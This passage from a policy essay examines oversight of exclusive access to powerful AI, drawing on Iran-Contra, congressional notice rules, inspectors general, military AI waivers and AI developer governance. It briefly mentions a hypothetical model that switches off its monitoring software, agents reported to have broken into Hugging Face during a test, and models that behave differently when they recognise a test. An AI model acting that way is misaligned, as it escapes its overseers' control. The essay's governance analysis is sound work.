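This access was restricted, but quite far from the exclusive access that Forethought describes. Google and Microsoft develop AI models too, and had strong reason to report anything alarming about a competitor. Anthropic published a long account of the model's abilities and faults. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model independently and reported that the model had completed a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish in three of ten attempts.

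The lead did not last long, either. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later in April, and it completed the same simulation in two of ten attempts when the institute tested it. With so few attempts, the difference between the two models' results means very little. By Anthropic's account, its staff began using an early version of Mythos in late February, about two months before GPT-5.5 reached the public. The real gap between the companies was probably shorter, since OpenAI's staff would also have had their model before its release. On this measure, competition worked much as the critics of Forethought's scenario would expect, but one measure at one time cannot show how long a lead would last if AI did most of the research.

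The restriction was also imperfect. In late March, before the announcement, *Fortune* reported on the model after finding a draft about it in a data store that Anthropic had left unsecured. In April, Anthropic said it was investigating a report that outsiders had gained access to Mythos through a contractor's systems. Such failures ease concerns about a secret monopoly but increase the concern that criminals could get access to the model.

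Anthropic alone chose the members of Project Glasswing. A hospital or small foreign bank that depended on flawed software had no right to join and had to rely on the software's maker to fix it in time. Large companies were the obvious choice because their software reaches the most people, but they also got an early look at a valuable product. Officials who choose the government's trusted partners have similar power.

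Between late February and the announcement, access was closer to exclusive, because Anthropic's staff had the model and its customers did not. Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review of the model's behaviour before making the early version widely available to its staff. Giving so many people access offers some protection against misuse by a few leaders. But this kind of review examines what the model might do by itself, and a leader could misuse a perfectly obedient model. To detect that, someone outside the leader's control would need to see records of what the leader had asked it to do. The Glasswing partners could test Mythos, but their tests would not show how Anthropic's executives used it.

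## Rules that keep direct routes accountable in government

In the mid-1980s, a few White House officials with close access to President Ronald Reagan ran foreign operations that Congress had forbidden or did not know about. The resulting scandal, the Iran-Contra affair, led Congress to rewrite the law on secret presidential decisions.

### The Iran-Contra affair

The National Security Council staff works in the White House and coordinates the advice the president gets from the State Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The national security adviser runs it, sees the president almost daily and does not need Senate confirmation. From 1984 the staff also ran its own operations. Oliver North, a Marine lieutenant colonel on the staff, organised money and weapons for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Congress banned the intelligence agencies from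 helping the contras from October 1984 to October 1986, but North and his superiors held that the ban did not cover the staff.

The staff also took over secret sales of American missiles to Iran, which the administration hoped would free American hostages in Lebanon. A covert action requires a "finding", the president's formal determination that it is important to national security. The encyclopedia entry *Iran-Contra Affair* describes three findings. Reagan gave only oral approval for the first shipments, which went through Israel in 1985. The CIA helped with another shipment that November, and its general counsel then drew up a finding to cover it retroactively. John Poindexter, who became national security adviser in December, later admitted destroying that document.

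In the third finding, a written one dated 17 January 1986, Reagan ordered the director of central intelligence not to tell Congress about the sales. George Shultz, the secretary of state, and Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, had argued against the sales ten days earlier, but neither was in the room when Poindexter explained the finding to the president. Reagan signed it and later said he had never read it. Congress learned of the sales in November, after a Lebanese magazine reported them.

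By then North had sent at least $3.8 million of the proceeds to the contras. Poindexter testified that he had approved this without telling Reagan, so that the president could truthfully deny knowing about it. Colleagues who knew how often Poindexter saw Reagan could easily assume that the president had agreed.

Investigators disagreed about who was responsible. Congress's committees concluded that members of the council's staff had conducted the activities and covered them up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Findings Leave Little Doubt Laws Were Violated* (1987). Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel who prosecuted the case, thought this let more senior people escape blame. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that he complained Congress had followed a theory of a "runaway conspiracy" and had not even called Reagan to testify. Walsh relied heavily on Weinberger's handwritten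 notes, which Weinberger had withheld until investigators found them in late 1991.

Reagan and other officials answered with a 1,149-page rebuttal. In the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan, Officials Denounce Report as ‘Fantasy’* (1994), former President George H.W. Bush accuses Walsh of making a crime out of normal friction between Congress and the White House. No court tested what Walsh wrote about people he never charged, but Weinberger's notes are hard to dismiss because he wrote them at the time and for himself.

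This dispute affects which rules would have helped. The Office of the Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary* records that Shultz and Weinberger both dissented from the Iran policy, and that Weinberger eventually ordered his department to supply the weapons anyway. The sales went ahead even though two of the most senior cabinet members knew and objected, so someone outside the executive branch needed to know as well. Closer supervision inside the White House might have been enough if a few staff members had deceived everyone else.

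The courts punished few of those responsible. According to the National Archives, juries convicted North on three counts and Poindexter on five, but appeal judges vacated all eight convictions. In North's case, they held that the testimony he gave Congress under immunity had tainted his trial. In terms of Feaver's model, by granting immunity Congress had made the agent's actions more likely to be discovered but less likely to be punished.

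### Findings and notice to Congress

Congress rewrote the law on covert action in 1991. The U.S. Code now forbids the president to authorise a covert action without a finding. The finding must be in writing unless the government has to act immediately. In that case, according to PolicyRisk's *Presidential Approval and Reporting of Covert Actions*, officials must record the decision at once and turn the record into a written finding within 48 hours.

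| What went wrong | What the law now requires | How officials could still get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan approved shipments orally | A written finding, within 48 hours at the latest | Classify the operation as traditional military activity, which needs no finding |
| A CIA lawyer wrote a finding after the shipment | No finding can cover an action already taken | Act without a finding and hope that nobody learns of it |
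| White House staff ran operations outside the departments | A finding for covert action by any part of the government, naming those that take part | Encourage a foreign government or private donor to act alone |
| Congress heard ten months late | Notice to the intelligence committees before the operation starts | Delay the notice and explain why later |

Only the president can start this process, so the committees depend on government lawyers to recognise a covert action. The rule still gives a CIA officer a good reason to refuse an informal request from the White House, because she would be helping to break the law unless a signed finding names her agency.

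The president may limit notice of a covert action to the "Gang of Eight" if he decides that "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" make this essential (Congressional Research Service, 2013). The eight are the party leaders in both houses and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2010), the report that accompanied the 1991 law reserved such limited notice for operations so sensitive, or so dangerous to the people involved, that as few individuals as possible should know.

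The eight people told about a programme may still be unable to judge it. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller attended a restricted briefing on the National Security Agency's surveillance programme, which the administration did not treat as a covert action but disclosed to a similarly small group. He could not consult his staff or a lawyer. He wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand that he could not fully evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it, and kept a sealed copy of the letter. Paul Nitze was in much the same position when he read Edward Teller's claims about the X-ray laser, but unlike Rockefeller, he did not know he was missing something.

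The House intelligence committee tried to abolish the Gang of Eight provision in its draft of the 2010 intelligence bill. The final law kept it but made restricted notice harder to prolong. The president must give the committees' other members a general description of what he is withholding. After 180 days he must either let them all see the finding or explain again why he cannot.

The president can also delay telling anyone in Congress. When the law passed, President Bush said he expected to give notice within a few days in such cases, but he claimed a constitutional power to wait longer. A president who repeated Reagan's order of January 1986 and kept it from Congress for ten months would have to justify the delay under a much clearer law, but he could still claim the same constitutional power.

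### Secret programmes in the Pentagon

The Pentagon calls its most closely held projects special access programmes. When the defence secretary designates a new one, 10 U.S.C. 119 requires the department to tell Congress's defence committees and then wait 30 days before starting it. The department must also report each year on the cost and progress of existing programmes. The secretary can withhold details from the full committees if he thinks disclosure would damage national security, but he must then give them to the chairman and the senior opposition member of each committee.

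The 30-day wait gives members of Congress time to object before the department has spent much. They cannot veto the programme, but they can refuse to fund it. Officials can evade the rule by adding a new activity to a programme that Congress has already heard about, since members who recognise its name may not notice that its work has changed.

Notice is also only as reliable as the information it is based on. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney gave Congress an encouraging account of the A-12, a secret Navy attack aircraft. Within weeks the contractors admitted that it was late and over budget. An internal inquiry found that officials had seen signs of serious overruns that never reached Cheney. Secrecy had limited how many people could check the figures, and those closest to the project were hopeful about it. Cheney cancelled the aircraft in January 1991.

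### Inspectors general

Under a 1978 law, the inspector general who audits and investigates a US government agency reports both to the agency's head and to Congress, which the head does not control. This arrangement is called dual reporting. The head receives the inspector's regular report first and can add comments, but must send it to Congress unaltered.

Inspectors can open most investigations themselves, including after a tip from an employee. For "particularly serious or flagrant" problems, they can write a seven-day letter, which the head of the agency must forward to Congress within seven days. The inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency sent one in 2019 to report that the agency's chief of staff was refusing to answer investigators' questions. Inspectors rarely use these letters, perhaps because the threat of one often gets them what they want.

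The system has two weak points. The secretary of defense can stop an investigation on national security grounds, although he must tell Congress, and an agency head can fail to forward a complaint. In August 2019 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies received a complaint about a telephone call between President Trump and the president of Ukraine. He judged it urgent and credible, and a separate law also sets a seven-day deadline for forwarding such complaints to Congress. The acting director of national intelligence consulted the Justice Department, whose lawyers decided that the law did not apply, and he held the complaint back. But the inspector general told the House committee that a complaint existed, so members could demand it, and they had it before the end of September. Trump removed the inspector general the following April.

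#### The removals of January 2025

A president may remove an inspector general but must give Congress 30 days' notice. In 2022 Congress added a requirement that the president give detailed reasons specific to the case. On 24 January 2025 the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including Robert Storch at the Pentagon. The dismissals took effect immediately, and the White House cited "changing priorities".

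Eight of them sued. On 24 September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law, and she did not think the question was close. But she declined to reinstate them, because Trump could give Congress the notice and lawfully dismiss them again a month later.

Her reasoning is sensible on its own terms, but it leaves the rule with very little force. The law could not have kept Storch in his job against Trump's will, but it would have given members of Congress a month to ask which investigations he had open and whether any of them explained the dismissal. By September, a court could not restore that month. The notice requirement is still law, but a president who ignores it can expect a court to rule the dismissal illegal without reversing it.

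Inspector general offices kept working. In December 2025 the Pentagon's acting inspector general reported that Secretary Pete Hegseth had broken department policy by sending details of a planned air strike from his personal phone over Signal, a commercial messaging app. Hegseth declined an interview and gave a written statement. Signal had automatically deleted some messages, so investigators relied partly on copies published by a magazine whose editor had been added to the chat by mistake. An acting inspector can evidently still embarrass a secretary, at least when the leaders of a Senate committee have publicly asked for the investigation. It is harder to know which investigations an acting inspector without job security chooses not to open.

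### The operational test office

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, with ordinary soldiers using them against a mock enemy. Congress created the post in 1983 because it distrusted tests run by the offices that wanted to buy the weapons. The director reports directly to the secretary of defense, without going through the officials in charge of buying, and sends an annual report to the secretary and Congress at the same time. Before a major weapon goes into full production, the director must also tell them whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective.

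The weapon's schedule triggers that last report, so no one has to complain first. A programme's supporters can still avoid it by keeping the programme out of the category that requires the report, or by putting so many units into service early that full production hardly matters. They can also reduce the number of people available for testing.

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said this would save more than $300 million a year and remove work that duplicated testing elsewhere. The armed services have their own test agencies, so some of the work probably did overlap. But those agencies answer to service chiefs who usually want the weapon, and Congress created the office because of that problem. Press reports noted that the cut came soon after the office decided to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the president's planned missile shield.

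Congress had fixed the director's duties in law but not the number of staff, so Hegseth could halve the office without changing its access to him or to Congress. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would go further and cut the office's funding by two-thirds. By mid-November 2026, Congress had not settled that budget, and the office still had all of its legal duties and about half of its former staff.

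### Records of contacts and expiry dates

Some rules require a record of who talked to decision-makers before a decision. A 1993 executive order sets such a rule for the White House office that reviews draft regulations. Only the office's head or a chosen deputy may discuss a draft with people from outside the government, and the office must publish a log of the date, names and subject of each discussion. Companies and campaigners can then see that a rival has had a meeting and ask for one of their own.

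The rule applies whenever anyone seeks such a meeting. It reveals that a conversation took place but very little of what people said, and a lobbyist can avoid it by talking to somebody else. It did not cover David Sacks's phone call to Trump about the AI order in May 2026, because an executive order is not a draft regulation and the president does not have to log his calls. A log of outside contacts on pending executive orders would have let the people who wrote the order learn of the call that morning, provided somebody around the president was willing to record it.

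Expiry dates limit decisions that have already taken effect. If a power lapses on a fixed day, the people who want to keep it must make their case again, and their opponents don't have to pass anything to end it. In March 2020 the FBI lost a broad power to demand business records in intelligence investigations, because Congress and the president could not agree on renewing it.

The effect of an expiry date depends greatly on who can renew it. A national emergency also expires after a year unless the president extends it, but the president usually benefits from the emergency powers. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it.

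An expiry date also has to come before the decision becomes hard to reverse. In the earlier example of the Pentagon's convoy software, going back to the old tool was easy in June but slow by December. A 60-day waiver would have forced a new decision in early July, while a one-year waiver would have delayed that decision until it was hard to refuse.

### Waivers for military AI

Congress has already applied some of these ideas to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Pentagon directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before development begins and three to approve it again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the department to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of a waiver, according to *The NDAA*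 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a guide to the AI provisions in the annual act. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, the weapon it covers and how long it should last. It must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the officials who can ask for such a waiver, and the deputy secretary grants it. The same two officials receive the monthly reports on Hegseth's fastest AI projects, which makes a notice to someone outside the department especially useful.

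The notice still leaves gaps. Basumallik and his co-authors note that the department does not have to tell Congress when it extends a waiver beyond the expected period. They propose an update whenever that happens and regular reports on waivers with no end date. The rule also covers only this one directive, so nobody would have to notify the committees if the Barrier Removal Board shortened testing of convoy software, which is not a weapon.

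The directive may also change, since on 5 June 2026 Trump ordered Hegseth to update it within 90 days. If a new version dropped part of the review, the department could skip that part without a waiver or the notice that a waiver requires. An earlier law partly addresses this by requiring a briefing to the committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. Members would then learn that the rule had changed, but not which weapons had skipped that part of the review.

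A published register would be broader. For each waiver, the department could list the rule, the project, the reason, the official who signed and the end date, with a classified version for Congress where necessary. Outsiders could then see which systems had been excused from a rule. Officials could still evade the register by rewriting or reinterpreting the rule, though that is harder to do quietly.

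### Logs, audits and disclosures

Like *AI-Enabled Coups*, Forethought's 2026 paper *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* raises the concern that AI could replace people who might refuse an unlawful order. Its example is the South Korean commanders who refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis. AI companies cannot easily watch for abuse because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data about how officials use their models.

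Forethought therefore wants the government to keep comprehensive logs of its AI use and treat them as federal records. Officials cannot lawfully destroy a federal record without permission from the National Archives. If North had arranged his shipments through an AI system with such logs, shredding his papers would not have removed the evidence. A commander could get around the rule by using an unofficial system, as Hegseth did with Signal, or by classifying the logs so highly that few investigators could read them.

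Nobody could read all of these logs, so Forethought also proposes that software flag suspicious behaviour and report it automatically to a congressional committee or a special court. This could produce more alerts than investigators can check. Suppose the department's AI systems take a million actions a day, of which ten are improper, and the software wrongly flags one harmless action in every thousand. Even if it catches all ten, the committee receives about 1,010 alerts a day, and 99 per cent of them are false. Twenty investigators could just about keep up if each cleared 50 a day, but a committee with only two would soon stop checking. Whoever sets the threshold for flagging an action can also decide what the committee sees, so the agency under examination should not control that threshold alone.

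Forethought argues that AI is easier to audit than people because it "thinks out loud", producing text as it works through a problem. This text helps auditors, but researchers have found that it can omit things that influenced the answer. A log of what officials asked the system to do may be better evidence, because it records their requests regardless of how the system interpreted them.

Automatic alerts would need skilled investigators, and Forethought wants to expand the Government Accountability Office, the congressional auditor that reviewed the X-ray laser dispute. The office can start a review itself or at a committee's request. It already examines military programmes, but intelligence agencies have long resisted its auditors, and few auditors anywhere know how to test a frontier AI model. Its budget is as vulnerable to cuts as the test office's. In 2025 a House committee proposed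 cutting it by about half, though Congress kept it level.

The rules on which AI systems the Pentagon must assess also miss some important cases. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and his colleagues observe that some of the most powerful systems may have far fewer users. A model that only 40 people around the secretary could use would fall outside the definition, even though it would be a clear case of exclusive access.

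Employees may notice such a system first. Forethought wants people in national security jobs to be able to take concerns directly to Congress. Members of the armed forces already have a legal right to contact their representatives. Intelligence employees who want to give Congress classified information must go through an inspector general or follow an agency's instructions for doing so, and they have much weaker protection against retaliation than most civil servants. A complaint detailed enough to be useful may identify the person who sent it, so this protection matters as much as access to Congress.

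### The defence bill for 2027

The House and Senate versions of the next defence authorisation act take up parts of this agenda. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version by 18 votes to 9 (Breaking Defense 2026). According to Liang, the Senate version would write the review of autonomous weapons into law, so that a secretary could not abolish it by memorandum. Such weapons would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the department would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The test office would check whether the weapons work against enemies who adapt. Liang discusses these provisions alongside the proposed budget cut, which is difficult to reconcile with them.

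Basumallik and his colleagues note that the Senate text does not address the existing power to waive the review, so it is unclear whether that power would survive. They also suggest that detailed rules should expire after one or two years so they don't become obsolete. Expiry would suit technical standards, but it is risky for the basic duty to review a weapon, because opponents could end that duty by blocking its renewal, which is much easier than repealing a law.

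The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. It would create a programme for reporting AI incidents, an early draft of which is described in the law firm Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). Soldiers, civilian staff and contractors could report a system that operated outside its approved limits or caused unintended harm. Anyone who reported in good faith would be protected from adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone", so the department could still punish a contractor if it found a second reason. Reports would go to an official whom the secretary chooses, so the programme would provide a route to the top of the department but not, by itself, to Congress.

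Neither version had become law by 17 November 2026. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that negotiators were still working on a compromise and that neither house was likely to vote before December. Democrats had won both houses in the midterm elections and promised close oversight of the Pentagon from January. Members should therefore be more eager to read any notices they receive, but a rule is fairly weak if it works only when the president's opponents control Congress.

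### Whether the rules slow urgent work

Wiley Rein's lawyers warn that reporting duties could slow the Pentagon's adoption of AI, and that companies may hesitate to share unfinished models if every weakness goes into a report. Forethought concedes that some of its rules may slow adoption too, and takes this seriously because a democracy also has to survive foreign competition.

Much of this objection applies to rules that require permission first. Notice after the fact takes far less time. The waiver in the convoy example saved 75 days of testing, and it would still have done so if an official had spent three hours writing a register entry. A notice within 30 days would have reached Congress in early June, when the decision was still easy to reverse. Officials already work to shorter deadlines, since even an emergency covert action needs a written finding within 48 hours.

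The burden grows when Congress asks for hundreds of reports and reads few of them. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that both versions of the 2027 bill would repeal old reporting requirements, including about 40 in the House version. Congress also has trouble getting the reports it does want. Field finds that the Senate would withhold officials' travel money until some of those reports arrive, and two sections of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would limit travel funds for Michael's post in particular.

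Notifying members afterwards cannot help when a step becomes hard to undo within days. A day after General Hayashi's brigade crossed into Manchuria, Japan's cabinet felt unable to refuse it money. Sending an autonomous weapon into combat, or training a model on data that officials cannot afterwards remove, may be similarly hard to reverse. For such steps, the 30-day wait before secret programmes begin is a better model than the 30-day notice after waivers. When lives depend on speed, the wait should be shorter and fewer members should be notified.

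## Rules that keep direct routes accountable in AI developers

Congress can withhold money from a secret aircraft program, but it doesn't have this check on the models that OpenAI and Anthropic train because it doesn't fund them. A developer's own directors are usually best placed to stop a dangerous release, but they learn most of what they know from the chief executive. Safety staff, auditors and whistleblowers therefore need a way to reach the directors without going through the chief executive.

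People with other aims can use the same route. A researcher who has lost computing power to a rival team could tell the board that the rival's model is unsafe, and the directors would struggle to judge whether it is. OpenAI's directors faced this problem in 2023, when a memo warning them about Sam Altman came from someone who also wanted him dismissed.

### A warning nine days before release

Suppose a tester finds that a new model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. The company plans to release the model in nine days, and her manager deletes the finding from the report to the chief executive. She takes the finding to the board's safety committee.

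How well a direct route works depends on rules the company should have written beforehand. With a written remit, an employee knows that she may take a suppressed test result to the committee but not a complaint about her manager's temper. The remit also makes it harder for her manager to claim afterwards that she leaked confidential information. Everyone in the company should know who receives such reports, so that the people she criticises can use the route too. The recipient should keep a dated copy of each report that neither she nor the executives can change.

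The tester's manager and the chief executive then need a chance to reply. Engineers may already have fixed the fault, or she may have tested the model with an old version of the monitoring software. OpenAI's directors skipped this step in 2023 because a warning would have given Altman time to rally support. A committee with the same worry could copy the test records on the first day, put the release on hold and ask for a reply by the fifth day. It could withhold her name, although in a small team her colleagues might guess it.

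The decision then has to come from the body entitled to make it. The tester cannot stop the release and should not be able to. The committee can stop it if its charter gives it that power, and otherwise the full board has to vote. If the directors do whatever she recommends without asking anyone else, they have in effect delegated the decision to her.

### Committees, trustees and auditors

OpenAI and Anthropic both have bodies that could receive such a warning. The last row of the table is a proposal for any AI developer.

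| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | Can it stop a release? | Who can abolish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company | Safety reports, and information it requests from executives | Yes | The Foundation's board, although OpenAI promised two state attorneys general that it would keep the committee |
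| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Notice of major corporate changes, and matters on which executives want advice | Only through the directors it elects | Shareholders, without the trustees' consent, if enough of them agree |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic, from its own staff | Test results and reports of broken safety rules | Jointly with the chief executive, under the policy in force until February 2026 | Anthropic's board, by changing the policy |
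| Internal audit | The board | Records of how the company manages risk | No | The board |

#### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The committee has the strongest formal power of the four. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. According to CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), the committee has the final say on new models, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026.

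Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, joined the committee that month. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He seems unlikely to approve releases out of politeness, but he is only one member of the committee.

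The committee also depends on staff it does not manage. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether one such group still exists. The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed. Whichever account is right, executives can reorganise the people who gather the evidence without changing the committee's powers. The Pentagon's test office similarly kept all its legal duties when Hegseth halved its staff.

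In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the committee and published the letter. OpenAI told CNBC that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive company information (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, when it investigated a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a cybersecurity test.

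Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, told the committee that former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly, and that nobody could tell what was allowed if normal conduct could become grounds for dismissal within a month. Outsiders cannot judge the dismissals without seeing the messages. But a clear written rule on what staff may tell evaluators would have helped whichever side was right, because the committee could have compared the researchers' conduct with it. The three also wrote only after they had lost their jobs, and a route that employees use only after dismissal is little help nine days before a release.

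#### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. When Anthropic set up its trust, it explained that this legal form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it. The trust is meant to provide that accountability. It has five seats, and its trustees hold no shares in Anthropic for their own benefit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board.

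The trustees cannot halt a release or dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They have to work through directors, and their power to choose those directors is limited. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a board of seven. The trust elects three directors, and the other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must consent to that person's appointment or removal. If the first six split evenly on whether to stop the release of a risky model, the seventh decides. If that seat is empty because the founders have rejected every nominee, the motion to stop the release fails on a tied vote.

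A trustee who might want a job at Anthropic also has a reason to stay friendly with its executives, which could weaken the trustee's independence. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one seat fell vacant in August when the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became the company's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he had gone easy on the company. A ban on hiring trustees for two years after they leave would reduce the incentive to please executives.

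The designers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust included a failsafe in case the trustees behave badly. They explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required majority grows over time.

In 2026, Anthropic's founders gained a special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most shareholder matters and has no expiry date. The first draft of the company's filing did not include the share, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), but a later draft added it. Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the seven founders decides how to vote it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the arrangement as allowing the founders and employees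 together to overrule the trust.

This protects Anthropic's mission from investors who want quick profits, but much less from mistaken founders. Employees would still have to agree, which is a serious obstacle if they trust the trustees more than the founders. But at OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

Experience with such guardians is short and discouraging. *Fortune* (2026) describes a Harvard paper in which Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter warn AI companies of "Ben & Jerry's risk". The name refers to the ice cream maker, which accused Unilever, then its owner, of dismissing its chief executive for supporting the company's political activism. *Fortune* counts three companies, including Anthropic, that have ever placed guardians of a mission above investors. Of the other two, one failed spectacularly and one has already had a crisis. Three companies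 are too few to show that the idea cannot work.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. According to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The tester's report would more naturally go to this committee, since trustees who can only replace directors would need more than nine days to act.

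#### The Responsible Scaling Officer and internal audit

The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's seven founders, took the post in 2024. Staff can report breaches of the policy to him anonymously, and reports about his own conduct can go to a director. He probably understands the test results better than any outside director would, but he is not independent of the executives whose decisions he reviews.

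In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes a more independent check by internal auditors who report directly to the board. Banks and other large companies already use this arrangement, in which managers handle risks, specialist staff set the rules and monitor compliance, and the auditors check both groups.

The auditors would take, say, 20 reports that went to the chief executive and compare each with the original test results. This would reveal the deleted finding even if the tester never complained. The auditors could also receive complaints from whistleblowers, but they would not decide whether the tester's model is safe.

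Schuett acknowledges that audits slow people down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that auditors find only what they are skilled enough to recognise. The board can reduce the risk of capture by hiring the head of audit, setting her pay and keeping the sole right to dismiss her. A lack of skill is harder to fix, because most people who can tell a good model test from a bad one already work for a developer or hope to.

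### Outside evaluators with desks inside

In September 2026, Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Outside testers had usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage inside the company before any customer uses it, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

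Anthropic began carrying out its promise on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic may remove certain material only, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of a model's design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified.

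Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. The arrangement is somewhat weaker than that, because a bank cannot remove its inspectors, while Anthropic offered access voluntarily and could presumably withdraw it. METR's main protection is that withdrawing access soon after a critical report would make Anthropic look terrible.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, carries out narrower reviews and needs permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture directly for evaluations, and that the two have run a joint business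 group since December 2025. Accenture is far too large to need Anthropic's money, but the people who run the joint business would still have reason to fear a harsh report.

If developers don't pay their evaluators, somebody else has to. Nonprofits can use donations, but there are few nonprofits and the companies are growing quickly. If every developer paid a levy into a fund that none of them controlled, an evaluator's income wouldn't depend on its verdicts. Making all of them pay would probably require a law.

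OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the assessors credible and the planned work valuable, but finds that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it may still widen access.

Evaluators have a hard job even with full access. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. For example, an evaluator with access to the records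 could disprove the claim "Our monitors cover every internal use of the model" in an afternoon, but not a claim as general as "The model is safe."

Evaluators can have agendas too. One who thinks AI should develop more slowly might describe a minor fault in alarming terms. Publishing their findings helps here as well, because the developer can respond publicly and another evaluator can repeat the work.

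#### The White House accord

On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, and work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the fourth promise, that each company would designate "an independent committee of the board of directors" to receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

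This design is sensible because it gives the auditor a known recipient other than the chief executive. But each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no regulatory requirement either. An independent committee is also weaker in a company whose founder can replace its members. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could vote out directors at the next election if they blocked a release he wanted.

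### What the law requires

Some duties bind developers whether or not they feel cooperative.

| Arrangement | What a developer has to do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and give safety staff an anonymous reporting channel | Law, in force since January 2026 |
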